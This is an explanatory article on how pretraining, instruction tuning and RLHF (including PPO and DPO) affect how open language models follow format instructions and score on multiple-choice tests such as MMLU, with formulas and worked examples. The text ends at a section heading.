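# How instruction tuning and RLHF shape the way open language models follow format instructions and answer multiple-choice tests

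## Base models, tuned models and multiple-choice tests

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is to follow. Developers build one in stages. The first and largest stage, pretraining, produces a network that continues documents. Later stages, chiefly instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turn it into an assistant that answers requests, often in the format the user asked for, such as a table or a single letter.

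Researchers compare the finished models on standard tests, many of them multiple-choice. Each question has one right letter, but a language model produces only probabilities and text. Whoever runs the test has to choose the prompt and decide which part of the output counts as the model's answer, and the later training stages change that output.

### Tokens and probabilities

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. Barolo (2026) puts the usual vocabulary size at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens in *From Tokens To Agents*. Different models' tokenizers split the same sentence differently.

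Given a sequence of tokens (the prompt), the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and these add up to 1. In Barolo's illustration, a model given the words "The study found that" might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and 5% to "men", and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. To write text, the software picks one token, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again. It repeats this until the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. The software may always pick the most probable token or draw one at random according to the probabilities.

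An evaluator can therefore get either probabilities or generated text from a model. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the probabilities for a given prompt stay the same from run to run, apart from small numerical differences. Text sampled at random from the model can differ each time.

The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with all the earlier ones in place. For a prompt *x* and an answer made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ:

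$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Multiply enough numbers below 1 and the result becomes too small for a computer to handle reliably, so evaluation software adds logarithms instead:

$$\log P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and more negative values mean less likely text. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.1. The natural logarithms of the two probabilities are about −0.69 and −1.61, which add up to about −2.30, the logarithm of 0.1. Each token's log-probability is at most zero, so adding a token never raises the total. This complicates comparisons between short and long answers.

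### What a base model does with a question

A base model is the result of pretraining, in which a model processes trillions of tokens, mostly from web pages but also from books, code and academic papers. At each position, the model predicts the next token. The training software compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers inside the network) to give that token a higher probability. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is always the next token in the text.

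A base model has learned many facts, but its training did not specifically teach it to answer questions. Lambert notes that a base model prompted with "What is the capital of France?" may continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, uses the same example and explains that in the training data one quiz question usually comes before another. A second question is therefore a good prediction of the text that follows.

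Lambert also prints a real case in which a base model and a tuned model both name the right president but differ in what else they write. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, supplied "George W. Bush" and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and some calendar trivia about the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training a Llama 3.1 model further, gave Bush's name and dates in office in two sentences and stopped.

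In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked two models what a list named C was for in a short computer program. The base model, GPT-3, continued the question as if it were the first line of an exam item, writing four options lettered A to D and choosing none of them. InstructGPT explained the list in prose, though not quite correctly. Ouyang and colleagues picked this prompt to show the contrast, and they add that GPT-3 did answer the question about half the time, so its tendency to continue the question rather than answer it is fairly loose.

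Whether a base model answers as asked can depend on the wording of the prompt. A prompt that ends "Question: What is the capital of France? Answer:" resembles a common pattern on the web, as machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka observes, so the model may continue it with "Paris". A request for the same fact as a JSON object (a notation that other programs can read) with one field, an exact key and no additional text is harder. The model must meet several conditions at once, and pretraining did not specifically reward meeting them. An instruction about the form of the output is called a *format constraint*. Meeting it is separate from answering correctly, since a reply can be valid JSON but name the wrong city, or name Paris in a sentence that a program expecting JSON cannot parse.

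A *few-shot prompt* can also get a base model to answer in the right form without any instruction. It puts several solved examples before the real question, all in the same layout, so that an answer in that layout becomes the most likely continuation. Lambert gives the usual number of examples as three to eight, sometimes more. The examples change the text the model is continuing but leave its parameters unchanged. A prompt without examples is *zero-shot*.

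### The later stages, and what "open" means

Lambert sets out three kinds of further training, usually in this order:

1. Instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning, continues next-token training on pairs of a request and a good answer.
2. Preference training, which includes RLHF, moves the model towards answers that people prefer, or that a second model predicts they would prefer.
3. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lets the model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever led to attempts that a checking program accepts.

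Some developers repeat steps in the list. According to Verma, the makers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, alternated between supervised training and reinforcement learning, doing each twice. A *tuned model* here means a base model given further training of this sort to answer requests. Its name usually includes "Instruct" or "Chat".

Developers often publish the base model alongside the tuned one, so the two can be compared directly. Barolo gave the same instruction to both versions of Ministral 3 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral. The base version continued the instruction as if it were a passage of text, while the Instruct version replied to it.

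Ministral is an *open-weight model*, which means anyone can download its parameters, run it on their own machine and read the probability of every token. Companies that sell access to a model over the internet may not provide these probabilities. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang tested a range of models for a Stanford leaderboard. They had every model write out its answer instead of reading token probabilities, because services such as Anthropic's for Claude 3 did not provide them. Barolo notes that only a few open-weight projects, such as the OLMo models, also release their training text. For most open-weight models, outsiders can therefore measure the model's behaviour but don't know how many exam questions it was trained on.

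### Chat templates

A tuned model normally receives requests formatted with a *chat template*. The user's software holds the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: "system" for general directions, "user" for the person, and "assistant" for the model. The template converts this list into one sequence of tokens, including special tokens that mark where each message begins or ends and who is speaking. Developers format their tuning data the same way, so the model learns to write a reply where these tokens mark the assistant's turn.

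Chat templates can differ even between models tuned from the same base model. Hugging Face's documentation page *Chat templates* compares two such models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. Mistral-7B-Instruct's template puts a pair of instruction markers around each user message, while Zephyr's puts a role marker before each speaker's message. The page warns that such models perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. For many models, the input should end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

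That last failure closely resembles a base model's behaviour because tuned models still continue a sequence of tokens. Training has changed which continuations are likely after which markers. The marker that opens the assistant's turn prompts a tuned model to answer, much as the word "Answer:" prompts a base model.

### MMLU

The most common multiple-choice test in this field is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, with 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics and US history to professional law and medicine. Students gathered the questions from free online sources, including practice material for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam. Every question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. Non-specialists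 recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk got 34.5% right, and the team estimated that experts would get about 90% in their own fields.

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure what a model had learned in pretraining, and their procedure suits a model that continues text. The prompt opens with a line that introduces multiple-choice questions with answers and names the subject. Up to five solved examples follow, drawn from five questions per subject that the team set aside for this purpose. The prompt then gives the real question and its options, and ends with "Answer:". The evaluator takes whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as its choice, so the model doesn't have to generate any text.

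Developers have since added much harder knowledge tests, including GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, both of which Lambert lists. MMLU is still useful for studying scoring methods, because its format is very simple and several teams have scored the same questions in different ways.

One of its items appears in Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a post about conflicting MMLU scores. The question is an unfinished sentence, "Glucose is transported into the muscle cell", and the options complete it:

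| Option | Text | Why it is right or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A | via protein transporters called GLUT4 | Correct: GLUT4 carries glucose across the muscle cell's membrane |
| B | only in the presence of insulin | Wrong because of "only": muscle contraction also increases uptake |
| C | via hexokinase | Wrong: this enzyme acts on glucose already inside the cell |
| D | via monocarbylic acid transporters | Wrong: monocarboxylic acid transporters (the item misspells the name) carry substances such as lactate |

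A base model given only this question and its options might write "Answer: A" and go on to a new question about glycogen, or it might add an option E. If five solved examples come before the question and "Answer:" comes after the options, the next token will very probably be one of the four letters. If generation continues past that letter, the model may well make up a seventh question in the same layout.

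A tuned model that gets the bare question through its chat template would more likely write "The correct answer is A", with a sentence or two about GLUT4. It might go through all four options before settling on one, or correctly explain that GLUT4 brings the glucose in and never mention a letter. A human marker would give the point in each case, but a program that looks only at the first token would find "The" or "Glucose" instead of a letter.

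The obvious remedy is a format constraint. Mai and Liang added the line "Answer with only a single letter" because Claude 3 responded to their few-shot prompts in complete sentences. Whether a model obeys such a line depends on its later training and has little to do with its knowledge of the subject being tested.

### Three explanations for one gap

Suppose one open-weight model scores 60% on MMLU and another scores 66%. The gap is unlikely to be luck, because the MMLU test set has 14,079 questions, which puts the standard error of each score at roughly 0.4 percentage points. The natural explanation, which may be correct, is that the second model knows more.

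The glucose item illustrates two other possible explanations for a difference in scores. Both models may have learned the fact about GLUT4, but only one may have been trained in a way that makes it likely to answer with just a letter, perhaps because its developers included many exam-style questions. Or the scores may come from different *evaluation harnesses*, the software that builds the prompts, runs the model and computes the result. One harness might compare the probabilities of the four letters, while the other searches a written reply for a choice.

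When two open models score differently, the difference may come from knowledge, trained answering habits or the scoring method. Open weights let anyone test part of this by keeping the model fixed and changing the scoring rule, or by keeping the rule and replacing a tuned model with its own base. Answering habits are the hardest of the three to isolate because they depend on training data that most developers do not publish.

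## Instruction tuning on example answers

A model develops its first answering habits during instruction tuning, when it trains on requests paired with good answers. The training method is mostly the same as in pretraining, but the text is different and not every token counts toward the loss.

### The loss on answer tokens

Software puts the request and the answer into the chat template, with an end marker after the answer. As in pretraining, the model then predicts each next token, and the training software adjusts the parameters to reduce the *loss*, a number that is high when the model gave the actual tokens low probabilities.

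Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, tuned open models on a dozen public datasets and wrote out the usual form of this loss. For a sequence of tokens *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, and a model with parameters θ:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{j} m_j \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_1,\dots,t_{j-1}), \qquad m_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t_j \text{ belongs to the answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

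Without *m*, this is the pretraining loss. Setting *m* to zero for the request is called masking. The model still reads the request, since every answer token's probability depends on all the tokens before it, but its predictions of the request's own tokens don't count toward the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard reasons for masking: a loss on the request wastes part of the training signal, and the model may memorise prompts instead of learning to respond to them.

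Developers differ on which parts of a conversation count as the answer. Wang and colleagues counted every assistant turn. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia counts only the last assistant turn in its multi-turn chat data, because it deliberately puts weaker replies into the earlier turns and wants the model to cope with them without imitating them. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on an open model from the Swiss AI Initiative, describes masking the output of external tools such as a weather service, because the model should read that output but never make it up.

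*MathShikkha* (2026) compares models tuned on only the final answers to Bangla maths problems with models tuned on worked solutions to the same problems. Masking can also affect results, so both groups use the same masking to isolate the effect of answer style.

### A letter and a sentence as targets

Take the glucose question again, with its options reordered so that the correct one, GLUT4, is C. One dataset might pair it with the answer "C", and another with "The correct answer is C." Both answers express the same fact. Assuming that each word is one token, training raises the probability of these tokens, each given the request and the answer so far:

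| Position in the reply | Target "C" | Target "The correct answer is C." |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | The |
| 2 | end marker | correct |
| 3 | | answer |
| 4 | | is |
| 5 | | C |
| 6 | | full stop |
| 7 | | end marker |

The first position matters most for multiple-choice tests. Suppose that before tuning the model gives "The" a probability of 0.30 there, "C" 0.10 and "A" 0.08. The network produces a raw score *z* for each token and converts the scores into probabilities *p*. The slope of the loss with respect to the score of token *k* is:

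$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = \begin{cases} p_k - 1 & \text{if } k \text{ is the target token} \\ p_k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training pushes each score in the direction opposite to its slope. When the target is "C", training pushes the score of "C" up by 0.90, and pushes "The" down by 0.30 and "A" down by 0.08. When the target is the sentence, it pushes "The" up by 0.70 and every letter down. It pushes the correct letter down slightly harder than "A", because the correct letter started higher. The model still learns that C is the right option, but at the fifth position, after the words "The correct answer is".

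Tuning also trains the model to predict the end marker. A model tuned on single-letter answers therefore learns to stop after one token, whereas a base model might go on to invent another question.

One example barely changes a model with billions of parameters, but thousands of examples with the same pattern produce a consistent behavior, which can depend on the request. If the data contains single letters after "Answer with only a single letter" and sentences after plain questions, the model minimizes its loss by giving each kind of answer when asked. Supervised training can thus teach a model to obey a format constraint. If the data contains only one kind of answer, ignoring the constraint doesn't increase the loss.

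### FLAN and T0: old datasets rewritten as instructions

In 2021 two teams built instruction data from existing datasets. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, used 62 datasets for tasks such as translation, sentiment classification and reading comprehension. They wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset and tuned a 137-billion-parameter Google model on the result to produce FLAN.

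Many of these tasks have a fixed set of answers, and evaluators usually scored them by comparing the probabilities of those answers, such as "yes" and "no". But a model may divide its probability for an affirmative answer among several phrasings, so "yes" can score lower than "no" even when an affirmative answer is more likely overall. Wei and colleagues therefore added the word OPTIONS and a list of the allowed answers to the end of each classification request. As a result, FLAN was trained on many examples of picking an item from a list and copying it exactly.

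The model did substantially worse on types of task it had not trained on when Wei and colleagues removed the instructions from the tuning data, leaving only inputs and outputs, or replaced them with the dataset's name. Even with instructions, FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tasks that mostly amount to finishing a sentence. Wei and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning doesn't help when the task already resembles pretraining.

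Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) built T0 in a similar project with volunteer prompt writers, described in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. Each prompt has an input template and a target template, often with a list of permitted answers. For a dataset of paired questions, the target might be "Duplicates" or "Not duplicates". The organisers removed prompts that asked for a numerical index, so where a dataset required the position of a phrase in a passage, T0 learned to copy out the phrase. Training on more prompt wordings per dataset raised T0's median accuracy on new tasks and made it vary less between wordings.

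This kind of data teaches a model to give a short answer in the permitted words and then stop. That suits multiple-choice tests very well, but it prepares the model poorly for a request such as "Write a polite reply to this email", which has no list of allowed answers.

### InstructGPT's demonstrations

Ouyang and colleagues based their training data on what people wanted to use a model for. Contractors, called labelers, wrote answers to 12,725 training prompts. The labelers wrote 11,295 of these prompts themselves, and the other 1,430 came from OpenAI's customers. The team turned some instructions into several training examples by changing the solved examples inside the prompt, so the set is somewhat less varied than its size suggests.

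Of a larger set of prompts, mostly from customers, that the team used in a later training stage, 45.6% asked for a piece of writing and 11.2% for ideas. Classification and question answering together made up about 18%. Labelers marked about a quarter of the demonstration prompts as containing an explicit constraint, not counting constraints about safety. So the model was trained on many kinds of request, some with instructions about form, each followed by an answer that a person had written to fit it.

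Most of the demonstrations were short. Answers to the labelers' own prompts averaged 38 tokens, with a median of 18, and answers to customers' prompts averaged 88. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 31 tokens in their sample of Flan V2, a later version of FLAN's data. The demonstrations therefore differed from FLAN mainly in the range of requests, more than in length.

Ouyang and colleagues also compared the two kinds of data directly. They tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN's data and, separately, on a sample of T0's, using roughly a million examples each time. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's replies to customers' prompts over the FLAN model's 78% of the time and over the T0 model's 79% of the time, each plus or minus 4 points.

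The team gives two reasons. Public datasets favour tasks that a program can mark, such as classification, which are a small part of what customers ask for. It is also hard to get a wide variety of realistic requests from these datasets.

However, InstructGPT had also gone through RLHF, so the 78% and 79% don't measure the effect of the demonstrations alone. A fairer comparison is with the version of GPT-3 fine-tuned only on the demonstrations, against which the FLAN model won 29.8% of the time and the T0 model 26.8%. Even without RLHF, training on the demonstrations worked better than training on a far larger collection of rewritten datasets, at least on prompts like the ones the demonstrations were written for. The FLAN and T0 models could easily have won on a test made of classification tasks.

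### One base model, many datasets

Wang and colleagues come closer to isolating the data, because they tuned the same base model, Meta's LLaMA 13B, on each of their datasets in turn. They scored every result on MMLU without solved examples. They also had GPT-4 compare its replies to open-ended requests with those of an older OpenAI model, Davinci-003. Four of the datasets show the pattern:

| Tuning data | Average answer, tokens | MMLU, % | Wins against Davinci-003, % |
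|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaMA 13B) | – | 42.3 | – |
| SuperNI (rewritten datasets) | 38.7 | 49.7 | 4.2 |
| Flan V2 (rewritten datasets) | 31.2 | 50.6 | 3.2 |
| Open Assistant 1 (written by volunteers) | 212.5 | 43.3 | 58.1 |
| ShareGPT (users' chats with AI models) | 357.8 | 49.3 | 70.5 |

Flan V2 gave the best MMLU score of any single dataset and the worst record on open-ended requests. Choosing by MMLU alone would therefore favour it over ShareGPT, which would serve most users better. The win rates on open-ended requests exaggerate the gap, though, since they rise with the number of different tokens in a reply, and Wang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 favours long answers.

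ShareGPT consists of ordinary chat, yet training on it raised MMLU by 7 points, nearly as much as training on Flan V2 did. Exam-like data is evidently not the only way to raise MMLU scores. These scores cannot show whether such gains reflect new ability or easier access to what the base model had already learned.

Training on short answers can also lower test scores. After tuning on SuperNI, LLaMA's score on GSM, a test of school maths problems, fell from 14.5% to 4.0%, and its score on a set of reasoning puzzles fell from 39.3% to 4.5%. The prompts for both tests contained worked solutions for the model to imitate. The model had probably learned to answer straight away, without the working, rather than forgotten its arithmetic. Tuning on Flan V2 caused no such drop, so short answers alone don't explain it.

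### The same questions in four formats

A more recent experiment, described in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), changes the form of the training questions but keeps their content. The researchers began with 80,694 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks in English and Chinese, including MMLU. Four language models selected the questions that make sense without their options and have a single answer. The same models then rewrote those questions and checked one another's work, which left 11,842 questions.

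Each question exists in four formats: multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended. The glucose item could become the true/false claim "Hexokinase carries glucose into muscle cells" or the open-ended question "Which transporters carry glucose into muscle cells?" With three wordings per format, the collection has 142,104 entries. Human checkers judged that 97.8% of a sample kept the original meaning and 91.7% kept the original answer. The team set aside all versions of 2,366 questions for testing, so no test question appeared in training in another form.

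A model *solves* a question in a format if it gets at least two of the three wordings right. Write *s* for the number of formats, from 0 to 4, in which it solves question *q*, and *N* for the number of questions. The two main measures are:

$$\text{pass@4} = \frac{\#\{q : s(q) \ge 1\}}{N}, \qquad \text{pass}^4 = \frac{\#\{q : s(q) = 4\}}{N}$$

Pass@4 is the share of questions that the model solves in at least one of the four formats, and pass^4 is the share that it solves in all four. Liu and colleagues divide pass^4 by pass@4 to get cross-format robustness, the fraction of questions solved in at least one format that the model solves in all four.

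The main experiments use GLM4-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters. In one run, every training question appeared in all four formats. In two others, which the team calls FormatMix, 30% of the questions did and the rest stayed multiple-choice. One of these picked the 30% at random, and the other picked questions on which the model's accuracy varied most between formats. A control run had as many training examples as the FormatMix runs, all of them multiple-choice. The results, in percent:

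| Training | pass@4 | pass^4 | Robustness | Multiple-choice | True/false | Fill-in | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.69 | 12.08 | 15.75 | 47.69 | 62.55 | 24.78 | 26.60 |
| All questions in four formats | 92.22 | 19.61 | 21.26 | 52.65 | 77.47 | 32.53 | 34.21 |
| FormatMix, random 30% | 90.41 | 16.95 | 18.75 | 51.56 | 73.92 | 27.98 | 30.66 |
| FormatMix, targeted 30% | 90.15 | 17.75 | 19.69 | 51.11 | 73.92 | 28.42 | 30.71 |
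| Multiple-choice only | 81.57 | 12.09 | 14.82 | 53.20 | 63.54 | 22.61 | 26.57 |

The bottom row matters most for anyone comparing test scores. Multiple-choice training produced the highest multiple-choice score, 5.5 points above the starting model. On the same questions, it gained nothing in the open-ended format and lost 2 points in the fill-in format, and pass^4 did not change. Any facts the model learned did not help it in the two formats where it had to produce the answer itself, so the multiple-choice gain alone is not enough to show that it knew more.

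Training GLM4-9B in four formats raised its pass^4 from 12.08% to 19.61%, far more than chance would explain with 2,366 test questions. The gap between the two FormatMix runs is small enough that it could be due to chance. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Its pass^4 rose from 6.69% to 13.44% with all four formats, but only to 6.80% with multiple-choice alone. GLM4-32B started at 25.99%, higher than any GLM4-9B result, and rose to 31.11%.

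A high pass@4 doesn't require much knowledge, because a model that guesses on true/false questions will get at least two out of three right half the time. Most of the rise in pass@4 probably comes from the true/false format. Even the best 9B model solved only about a fifth of its solvable questions in every format. The tuned models had also been trained on the test's formats, with questions from the same six benchmarks. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks outside those benchmarks, training in four formats raised open-ended accuracy only from 23.4% to 24.6%, while multiple-choice training lowered it to 22.3%.

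Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two model families and four text formats, and that language models marked the fill-in and open-ended answers. The screening also removed about 85% of the original questions, including those that only make sense alongside their answer options, so the findings may not hold for such questions, which are common in real exams.

### Instruction data in current open models

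Developers of current open models mix all these kinds of data and usually have other models write the answers. The text part of Apertus 1.5's instruction data has 3,707,851 examples, nearly 300 times as many as InstructGPT's demonstrations. About a quarter are maths and reasoning, another quarter multilingual conversation and a fifth code. The mixture also includes 156,355 examples from MedMCQA, a collection of medical entrance exam questions with four options each. The developers removed examples that overlapped with 595 benchmarks, so this stage should not have included MMLU's own medical questions, but it did include many questions of the same type.

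About 185,000 of the examples cover format constraints. The Apertus team made many of these by adding constraints to ordinary requests and having other open models answer. The team kept an answer only if a program confirmed that it met every constraint and a language model judged it coherent. Some of the constraints come from IFEval, a common benchmark for following format instructions, so a good IFEval score partly reflects training on the same kinds of constraint.

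*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes similar filtering and reports what each type of data contributes. The team tuned a model on 100,000 reasoning examples, then repeated the run with up to 100,000 examples of one other type added. Adding requests with checkable constraints raised the IFEval score from 35.7% to 70.4%. It also raised MMLU from 52.4% to 64.1%, although these examples should contain few facts about law or medicine. Adding a similar amount of safety data raised MMLU by only 1.4 points, so the extra volume does not explain the gain.

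In Olmo 3's evaluation, the model writes out its reasoning, and a program then searches the text for the chosen letter. The MMLU gain most likely came from more replies ending in a clear answer that the program could find. The experiment doesn't prove this, since constraint data might also improve the reasoning, but the gain of nearly 12 points is twice the gap between the two imaginary models in the previous section.

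Nvidia already does something close to multi-format training. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes generating multiple-choice science questions, converting them into open-ended ones and producing several variants of the format and instructions. For the larger Ultra model, Nvidia also used a language model to remove science examples that didn't follow the requested format.

Unplanned patterns can also get into the data. The Apertus team counted the answer letters in some of its image datasets. In RSRCC, a set of questions about satellite images, the correct answer to four-option questions was A 40.8% of the time, B 54.3%, C 4.8% and D 0.1%. A model can lower its loss on such data by favouring A and B whatever the image shows. The team warns that this could inflate scores on test questions from the same source, though it has not measured the effect.

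## Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF requires only judgments about which of several answers from the model is better, whereas instruction tuning requires a good answer to every training request. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such judgments are often easier to collect than expert answers.

A rater may prefer a reply for its facts, its length, its tone or its layout. The comparison records only which reply the rater chose, so the model learns preferences about form along with preferences about content.

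### Fitting a reward model to rankings

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a labeler ranked four to nine answers, mostly from models that had gone through only the supervised stage. Ranking *K* answers yields *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36.

The team used these pairs to train a *reward model*, a 6-billion-parameter language model with a changed final layer. Instead of a score for every token in the vocabulary, it outputs one number for a whole prompt and answer. For one prompt, its loss is:

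$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^{+}) - r_\theta(x,y^{-})\big)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*<sup>+</sup> the answer the labeler preferred and *y*<sup>−</sup> the other answer in the pair. The number *r*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*, *y*) is the reward from a model with parameters θ. The factor in front divides by the number of pairs, so that a prompt with nine answers doesn't outweigh one with four.

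The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) turns the gap between two rewards into a predicted probability that a labeler prefers the first answer. A gap of 0 means 50%, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 3 means 95%. Adding 10 to every reward would leave the loss unchanged, because the loss depends only on the gaps.

The labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Reward models trained on comparisons from some of the labelers and tested on comparisons from the rest predicted the preferred answer 69.6% of the time, which is close to the rate of agreement between labelers.

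### PPO and the KL penalty

In the next step, the language model writes an answer to a customer's prompt, and the reward model, rather than a labeler, scores it. An algorithm called *proximal policy optimization* (PPO) then adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang's team ran this loop for 256,000 answers to about 31,000 different prompts.

Maximizing the reward alone would be risky. The reward model learned from answers much like those of the supervised model, and its scores may mean little for very different text. Rafailov and colleagues add that the language model could collapse onto a single high-reward answer. The objective that PPO maximizes therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the supervised model:

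$$E_{x,\;y\sim\pi^{RL}_\phi}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{RL}_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi^{RL}_\phi(x)\right]$$

- *E* stands for an average.
- π<sup>RL</sup><sub>φ</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability of answer *y* to prompt *x* under the model in training, whose parameters are φ.
- π<sup>SFT</sup>(*y* | *x*) is the probability of the same answer under the supervised model that PPO started from.
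- β sets the strength of the penalty. InstructGPT used 0.02.
- γ sets the weight of an extra term for ordinary pretraining text, drawn from the set *D*<sub>pretrain</sub>. It is 0 in plain PPO and 27.8 in the version called InstructGPT.

The first average is over answers written by the model being trained, so the average logarithm of the ratio is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the new model and the old one. It is zero when both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the new model favors answers that were unlikely under the old one. Labelers gave the best ratings to models trained with a penalty strength β of around 0.01 to 0.02, and poor ratings to models trained with β at 0 or 2.

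### How a reward changes the probability of each answer

Without the pretraining term, this objective has an exact solution. Take one prompt, and write π₀ for the supervised model and π for the new one. The quantity to maximize is:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\, r(x,y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Now define a candidate for the best model:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

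Dividing by *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving the first equation for the reward gives *r* = β log(π\*/π₀) + β log *Z*. Putting that into *J* cancels π₀ and leaves:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}$$

The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum is the KL divergence between π and π\*, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two are the same. So the best model is π\*, which gives each answer a probability proportional to its old probability times *e* raised to the reward divided by β.

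An invented example shows what this does to a multiple-choice reply. In the version of the glucose question where GLUT4 is option C, suppose the supervised model gives a bare "C" a probability of 0.6, a friendly reply that names C and explains it 0.3, and a refusal 0.1, and that β is 0.5. If the reward model gives 1 to the friendly reply and 0 to the others, the friendly reply's probability is multiplied by *e*², or about 7.39, to give 2.22. The three numbers now add up to 2.92, and dividing each by that total gives the middle column below. The last column gives the result when the prompt requires a single letter and raters reward following that instruction, so only the bare letter gets a reward of 1.

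| Answer | Before, % | Friendly reply rewarded, % | Bare letter rewarded, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| "C" | 60 | 20.6 | 91.7 |
| Friendly explained answer | 30 | 76.0 | 6.2 |
| Refusal | 10 | 3.4 | 2.1 |

In the middle column, the model picks option C at least as often relative to refusing as it did before, but on a test that expects a one-letter reply, C would be scored as its answer only a third as often. The same mechanism produces chatty openings or strict obedience, depending on what raters rewarded for that kind of prompt. If the comparisons include few prompts that demand one letter, the reward model has to extrapolate from ordinary conversation, where raters probably tend to prefer explanations.

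The result also depends on how likely the answer was before RLHF. If a bare letter had started at 0.1%, the same reward would have raised it only to about 0.7%. RLHF therefore works best on behaviors that instruction tuning has already made reasonably likely. The formula also describes an endpoint that real training runs may not reach. For example, with InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a reward gap of 1 would multiply the odds between two answers by *e*<sup>50</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup>.

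### Direct preference optimization

PPO is expensive, since it requires a separate reward model and has to generate new answers throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both, called *direct preference optimization* (DPO). They start from the same solution for the reward, *r* = β log(π\*/π₀) + β log *Z*. The reward model's loss uses only the gap between two answers to one prompt, and *Z* is the same for both, so it cancels. That leaves the reward gap in terms of the language model's own probabilities, and the loss for one pair becomes:

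$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y^{+}) - \beta\log\rho(y^{-})\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here ρ is the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, and θ now stands for the language model's parameters. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the largest updates for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

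In one pair, raters preferred the friendly reply to the bare "C". Before training, both ratios are 1, so σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. With the probabilities in the table's middle column, the ratio is 2.53 for the friendly reply and 0.34 for the bare letter. Their logarithms differ by 2, and multiplying by β = 0.5 gives 1, so the loss falls to 0.31. That 1 is the same reward gap as before, obtained without a reward model. The loss would be lowest at this gap if raters chose the friendly reply in 73% of such pairs, but it would keep falling as the gap widened if they chose it every time.

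Many developers of open-weight models have adopted DPO. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centered models, lists Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 among the models trained with it. The Jais team trained on more than 200,000 preference pairs, some of them about following instructions, and found that its models followed instructions better afterwards in English and Arabic.

### Format constraints in InstructGPT

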